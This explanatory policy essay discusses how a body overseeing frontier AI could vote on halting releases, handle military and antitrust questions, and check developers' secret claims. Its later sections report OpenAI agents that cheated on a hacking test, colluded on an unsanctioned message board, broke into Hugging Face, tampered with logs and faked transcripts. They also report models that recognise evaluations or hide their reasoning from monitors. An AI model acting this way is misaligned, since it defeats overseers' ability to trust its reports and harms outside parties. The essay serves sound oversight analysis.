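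A company's witnesses may not speak for everyone who works there, just as the Interim Committee's senior physicists did not speak for everyone on the bomb project in 1945. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a formal channel for technical staff who think a project is unsafe. Someone else would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous, and the process would have to settle the disagreement rather than just record it. Her proposal is for a government project, but a coordinating body could offer the same channel to developers' employees.

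### How many votes should it take to stop a release?

Suppose a body has three members, perhaps a civilian agency, an intelligence agency and a panel of outside scientists. Each spots a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so one member's error makes the others no more likely to err.

The probability that all three members miss a dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so if any one member can halt a release, the body stops 99.2 per cent of dangerous models. Under majority voting, at least two members must spot the danger. The probability that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the body stops 89.6 per cent of dangerous models. The same calculations with 0.1 in place of 0.8, and 0.9 in place of 0.2, give the share of safe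 models the body stops by mistake.

| Votes needed to halt a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| Any of these, if all three rely on one shared test | 80% | 10% |

The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, majority voting stops about 45 of them and 27 of the 950 safe ones. Letting any one member halt a release stops about five more dangerous models but also about 231 more safe ones, or 48 for each extra dangerous model. This is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 48 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make a pathogen, but probably not of one that gives bad tax advice.

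Requiring all three votes to block a model is harder to defend. Compared with majority voting, it blocks about 26 fewer safe models but lets through 19 additional dangerous ones.

A body could also use different rules for different lengths of delay. For example, any one member might be able to hold a model for two weeks, while a longer halt would need a majority. A false alarm would then delay the developer by two weeks, and the other members would have time to run their own tests.

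If all three members rely on the developer's tests, they will be right or wrong together. Assuming the tests are as accurate as a single member was, the body will stop 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, whatever the voting rule. Adding members would not help, and if the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, so would the body.

Agreement among members who have all read the same test report would also be misleading. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous and three independent members all call a model safe, the chance that it is dangerous is about 1 in 1,700. If the three have read the same report, the chance is about 1 in 87, twenty times higher, but the minutes would record a unanimous verdict in both cases.

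Members of a real body would probably share some evidence and gather the rest separately, so the results would fall between those for fully shared and fully separate evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they have chosen. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, though both depend on the developer for access.

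Biased members also change the figures. Suppose one of the three is the developer, which never votes to halt its own model. Under majority voting, both of the others must spot the danger, so the body stops only 64 per cent of dangerous models. If a halt requires a unanimous vote, the body can never stop any. If the biased member is instead a rival that always votes for a halt, a majority needs only one of the other two, and the body stops 96 per cent of dangerous models but also 19 per cent of safe ones. If the developer and the rival both sit under majority voting, their votes cancel out and the remaining member decides alone.

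### A seat for the military

The armed forces know things that the other members don't, such as how close an enemy is to having a similar model. They will also plan to use AI whether or not they have a seat on the body, so a body without them could advise the public that a model was unsafe while the army planned an operation that depended on it.

The effect of a military veto depends on what it covers. The military could use a veto over releases to keep a model from the public while using it itself. If it could veto a halt, it could go on using a model that every other member considered unsafe. An officer might have good reasons for either veto, but the other members would find them hard to judge without the clearance to hear them.

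The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the Pentagon's NSA something close to a veto over model releases. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

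The developer could still release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but if officials cannot agree, they have in effect approved the release. The opposite default would let officials block a model by doing nothing. A body's rules therefore need to cover what happens when time runs out, as well as how members vote.

The July version of FRONTIER largely avoids the military question. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a verifier would not count the danger from a lawful military operation. The Pentagon would therefore not need a veto, but the law would not have helped settle its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

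Giving the military a seat with a right of appeal to the president, like the one that officers had under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, seems better than giving it a veto. To appeal, the military must give its reasons to somebody who can hear secret evidence and whom voters can remove. Unlike that Act, a law on AI could briefly suspend a plan during an appeal, which would make sense if a developer were about to publish a model's weights.

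### Who should take the chair?

In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were making decisions about AI models. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) lists seven bodies that might be involved, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Council. If senators could not tell who was in charge, a developer would probably struggle to as well.

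An intelligence chief sees evidence about foreign programmes that few other officials can, which is an argument for the White House task force's choice of Jay Clayton. But intelligence agencies can seldom publish their reasons, and they may want to exploit the software flaws that a model finds. A defence official could make sure the armed forces carried out what the body agreed, but the Pentagon is also a large customer, and a chair from the Pentagon might have to rule on a dispute between the department and one of its suppliers.

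A civilian regulator can hold hearings, publish findings and defend them in court. Its interests are also closer to those of ordinary users, such as hospitals that need time to install patches. But it is hard to give a civilian enough authority for a defence secretary to listen. Britain's Minister for Co-ordination of Defence had the same problem in the 1930s.

FRONTIER would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules, license verifiers and receive incident reports. The title of one critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, suggests that the July version did little to establish the office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and personally decide on emergency orders. Because the Commerce Department also promotes American exports, the secretary would have to weigh a model's safety against the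 department's interest in selling it abroad.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Congress would have to reconcile this bill with the July version of FRONTIER, which made Commerce's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If both departments had separate shutdown powers, they could give a developer conflicting instructions during an emergency.

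Lieu's bill also shows how a body's powers can fail to cover the incident that inspired it. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

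### Advice, orders and written answers

An advisory body needs no new law, and developers may speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. But both developers and the Pentagon can ignore its advice. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a similar point about outside testers, who she says "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

A middle option between advice and orders is advice that the recipient must answer in writing. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot order safety improvements. But the transportation secretary must reply to each of its recommendations within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why.

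A body for AI would need faster answers. Suppose it recommends delaying a model for eight weeks and the developer has five days to reply by letter. If the developer refuses because its safeguards have improved, the body can test them. If it refuses and the model then causes the predicted harm, the victims' lawyers will have its written refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would give a developer's other obligations consequences. The Pentagon could answer in a classified letter copied to the congressional intelligence committees, though this would put less public pressure on it.

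Written answers would not be enough if a developer was about to release something catastrophic. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the July version of FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary issue binding orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

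This is much better for a developer than the export-control order that Anthropic received in June. The drawback is the high threshold. An order requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified.

MONITOR would instead require approval before the release of any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under a statute, companies would at least know they needed a licence. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before such a requirement had real force.

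### When rivals agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress in AI abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. If the four had then met and agreed to release nothing for six months, they might have broken the law.

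The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to hold back a product are usually in serious legal trouble. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition.

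Some approaches are less risky. Each company can decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed training its next model. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why companies might want an agreement. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Agreeing on a common way to test for dangerous abilities is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, since each company still decides for itself what to sell.

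The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers a possible solution. Section 708 allows companies to make voluntary agreements with one another for national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure.

The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may threaten national defence, and then consults the industry. A federal official chairs the meetings that draw up the agreement, and a full transcript is kept. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can extend it.

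A company that follows such an agreement can use it as a defence if sued under American competition law. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up one of these agreements so that companies could coordinate the supply of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic.

Frontier developers could use the same procedure to agree, for example, not to release any model above a certain level of cyber ability until software makers had patched the worst flaws the model had found. Companies could still decline to join, or leave later. The agreement would not protect them from European competition law, and it would require the support of a president who publicly dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. Five companies with legal permission to hold back products might also use their meetings to protect their profits at the public's expense. The transcript and the official chairing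 the meetings are partly meant to prevent this.

### Building the models together

Governments could bring developers' work into one project instead of coordinating separate developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. The partners would carry out the largest training runs together at highly secure sites, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining projects. Companies and countries would join to get access to the advanced chips they need. Belfield argues that this would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one state.

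In a partnership, developers and governments would see the same test results from the start. Allies might also gain a firmer claim to the models than Britain had in June. But the United States would lead the project, and an American president could presumably still stop exports. Belfield concedes that the case for a partnership would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips to make progress.

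Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme case, in which the US government centralises the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. She takes no position on whether this would be wise and asks how to make it safer. In her proposal, Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would measure risks, so that the people responsible for reducing a danger would not also decide how large it was. The project would also keep the option of giving up the race if it found no safe way to continue.

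She would base urgent warnings on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Similar speed would be useful for reporting an escaped AI model, but someone would still have to act on the warning.

The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Separate developers can test one another's claims, and one can refuse a use that another accepts. In a centralised project, whoever controlled the board would control the most capable AI in the country, and an engineer who objected would have no rival employer to go to. Hastings-Woodhouse lists "internal power grabs" among the emergencies the project should plan for.

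Her board would provide some protection, but perhaps less than she hopes. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. If a president can dismiss the experts who vote to pause a project, their authority does not bind the president, who is the person most able to misuse it.

Some critics would not trust any of these bodies with the most powerful models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar argues that people must not build AI too powerful for them to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. But he wants the government to have the power to block unsafe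 models, and suggests making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A ban would require fewer judgements about individual models, but someone would still have to decide which ones were too powerful to allow.

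## How can such a body check claims made in secret?

A coordinating body can check a secret claim only if someone outside the organisation making it sees the original evidence. Outside evaluators saw such evidence at Anthropic and at OpenAI in 2026, and both times learned things the company had left out of its public account. But the companies decided what the evaluators could see and publish, and no comparable inquiry into military use is public. Test results have also become harder to trust, because models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test.

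### Two kinds of secret

Developers hide their training methods and unreleased models from competitors and thieves, while armed forces hide their operations, their weaknesses and what they know about their enemies. Some dangers are visible only to someone who knows a fact from each side. Suppose a developer's engineers find that a model starts to ignore its earliest instructions after about forty hours of continuous work, and an army headquarters plans to run it for three days without a restart. To spot the problem, the engineers would need to know how long the army plans to run the model, but not where the army is fighting.

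Few people may hear both kinds of secret. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship and an investigation that can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Even a cleared engineer may read a classified document only if the job requires it. A general with the highest clearance, meanwhile, has no right to see a company's training data. A coordinating body would therefore have to arrange access separately for each group, perhaps like this:

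| Who | What they need to see | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| A few of the developer's engineers | The kind of military task, how long it runs and who supervises it | A clearance |
| Military testers | Known faults, test results and changes between versions | A confidentiality agreement with the developer |
| Civilian cyber officials | Flaws that affect public systems, whoever found them | Both |
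| The secretariat | The full evidence behind each claim | Both, and no stake in any developer or weapons programme |
| Rival developers | Test methods, and dangers their own models may share | Neither |
| Allied testers, such as Britain's AISI | The model, before release | The developer's consent and, in practice, Washington's |

Members could then share a judgement without sharing everything behind it. For each claim, the secretariat would record who had seen the original evidence, what they had requested but not received, and how much the conclusion depended on material the other members could not read. METR, the non-profit evaluator, already works on similar terms. A company may black out confidential material in METR's reports, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether the findings depend on the missing material.

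Precise written assurances can fill some of the gaps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, and METR used an "assurance checklist" to confirm its main assumptions. METR (2025) found that a similar checklist raised its confidence in its results for OpenAI's GPT-5. The armed forces could also complete a checklist, with questions such as whether a model can act without a person's approval. A checklist still depends on honest answers, and METR has acknowledged that its methods in the Anthropic review would not have withstood a developer determined to game them.

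### Anthropic's public and private estimates

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix the dangers of each new model. According to METR's description, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. METR was checking the company's records because, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

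METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff did not all agree on the overall estimate. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the current acceleration. The public part of the evidence is that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty would put that figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

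Much of the other evidence remains secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR described the redacted material in general terms but acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

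METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company's estimate was to two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*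 (2026) reports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that they were justified because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from competitors, but it applies less to officials who don't sell models. A coordinating body could ask to read all 100 pages, and Anthropic would probably be more willing to agree if the body included no rival developers.

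Deeper access may also make it harder to publish the results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. The three reviewers read only the internal version and did not see the further data that METR's other team received. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions.

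### What OpenAI's first account left out

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In their redaction statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

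The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

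This changes what OpenAI would have to repair, because better protection for the answers would stop an agent trying to steal them but not one trying to fool the scoring program. Military commanders who plan to use groups of agents would also need to know that agents can organise themselves without permission, as they did on the message board.

The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fake. A committee that relied on agents' own transcripts could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if the developer handed over everything it had. It would be safer to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's traces of the intrusion.

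OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, so the investigators learned less about what happened before and after it. METR took no payment for the work and is funded by donations, but it needs developers' cooperation to do this kind of research. It conducted both this inquiry and the one at Anthropic. A coordinating body would be wise to use more than one evaluator.

### Models that suspect a test

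An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to misbehave. The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

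A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, so the 96 per cent of tests in question may still have had some value. But suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that a test normally exposes 80 per cent of dangerous models, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 96 per cent of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then exposes only about 3 per cent of them, and a model that passes still has a 9.7 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the members have learned almost nothing from the test.

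Separate tests by the developer, the civilian agency and the military might not help much, because a model that recognises one artificial test may recognise all three. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could deliberately do badly.

Testers often look for suspicion in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when told to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace this evidence. Earlier in the year, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, divided oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. If audits become less reliable, a body will need more evidence from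 real use. For military models, much of that evidence is classified, which is another reason to have cleared staff in the secretariat.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may notice problems that no visitor would think to ask about. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on monitoring its models. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* cites a post in which Korbak reported hearing that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies to keep models monitorable and, according to the researchers' open letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

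Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their letter warned that such abrupt dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* adds that they feared OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its plans for resident outside auditors.

OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI did not publish details of the alleged breach, because it generally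 keeps employment matters private.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. Outsiders cannot judge the accounts without seeing the messages and the policy. Other employees may now be unsure how much they can tell an evaluator, even one their employer invited. A written agreement at the start of each inquiry could list who may speak to the evaluators and what they may hand over.

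### A protected route to government

American law gives employees some protection if they go to officials instead. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, also protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but METR is neither. While the bill was before the legislature, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* warned that catching a company that broke its safety promises would depend almost entirely on insiders, because legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits.

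These laws do not let an engineer disclose classified military uses. A 1998 law allows intelligence agency staff and contractors to take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head should then pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within a week. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The committees learned of its existence from the inspector general.

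A channel for employees to report concerns about AI would need an official authorized to hear both trade and military secrets, and a route to Congress that neither a developer nor an agency head could block. It should cover lawful but dangerous conduct, set a deadline for a reply, and protect the employee's job while somebody checks the claim. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and developers might respond to the channel by telling their staff less.

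### Evaluators who stay

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have supported independent evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator can follow a problem as it develops and does not need to know in advance which document to request. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in the software that monitors its AI agents.

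Residents may come to share their hosts' assumptions, or avoid findings that might end their access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years, and the resident inspectors did not recognise the problem before workers found the hole in 2002. AI evaluators could change posts every year or two, although each newcomer would take time to learn how the company worked.

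### Second teams and minority opinions

Giving a second team the same evidence can expose a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public evidence, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing.

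A second team can check a claim fairly only if it has access comparable to the first team's. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the training data or the model's inner workings, failed.

Second teams take time, let more people into the secret, and can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside experts, called Team B, the same intelligence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had. Team B judged the threat to be much greater, and later evidence showed that it had exaggerated much of it. Companies may also choose not to ask for a second opinion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done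 so when the report came out.

When people who have seen the same evidence still disagree, the secretariat can record the minority's view. This takes little effort and makes it harder for a chairman to present a divided committee as unanimous, but members may also dissent just to protect themselves if things go wrong. In an American intelligence estimate of October 2002, the State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the published version left out their dissent, and few members of Congress read the full document. A public summary should therefore at least disclose that a dissent exists and what question it concerns.

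### Deadlines and exercises

SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such deadlines stop a company from waiting until it has a flattering explanation. But early reports are often wrong about causes. OpenAI's first account of the break-in, for example, was wrong about the agents' motive. Separate deadlines would be sensible, one for the basic facts and a later one for the explanation. Emil Michael could build both into the reporting system he is designing for the White House.

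Evidence from data protection suggests that a legal deadline increases reporting. European rules that took effect in May 2018 required organisations to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours. Britain's privacy regulator received about 14,000 reports in the following year, up from about 3,300 in an earlier twelve-month period. Most needed no further action, so an AI body would need staff to pick out the serious ones. METR has proposed that developers log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

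In a joint exercise, the members rehearse their response to an incident. They might discover that the only engineer who understands a fault has no security clearance, and could arrange one in advance. CISA ran such an exercise in June 2024 with about 50 AI experts from government and industry. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information, which drew on this exercise and a second one. Exercises take up senior people's time and may reveal weaknesses to competitors. The guide shows that the participants could agree on a procedure, but there is little evidence yet that they would follow it under pressure.

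Joint testing of a real model is more demanding. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. They compared it with earlier models on biology, hacking and software tasks, and found that users could still trick it into giving answers its safeguards should have prevented. The two governments were therefore able to examine a company's unreleased model and publish a common result, but testing a military version together would also require them to share classified information about its use.

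### Closed reports to legislators

Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators could read it in a closed session without giving competitors the details. They could also compel the company to answer questions, and then change the law if they did not like the answers. However, this would raise the risk of leaks, and a company or the Pentagon could later claim Congress's approval for something its members barely understood.

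To check a secret claim about an AI model, legislators would need their own engineers with security clearances and access to the original test records. After a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult his staff, felt unable to evaluate the programme. Closed oversight worked better when the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff spent years reading more than six million pages of records and found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information.
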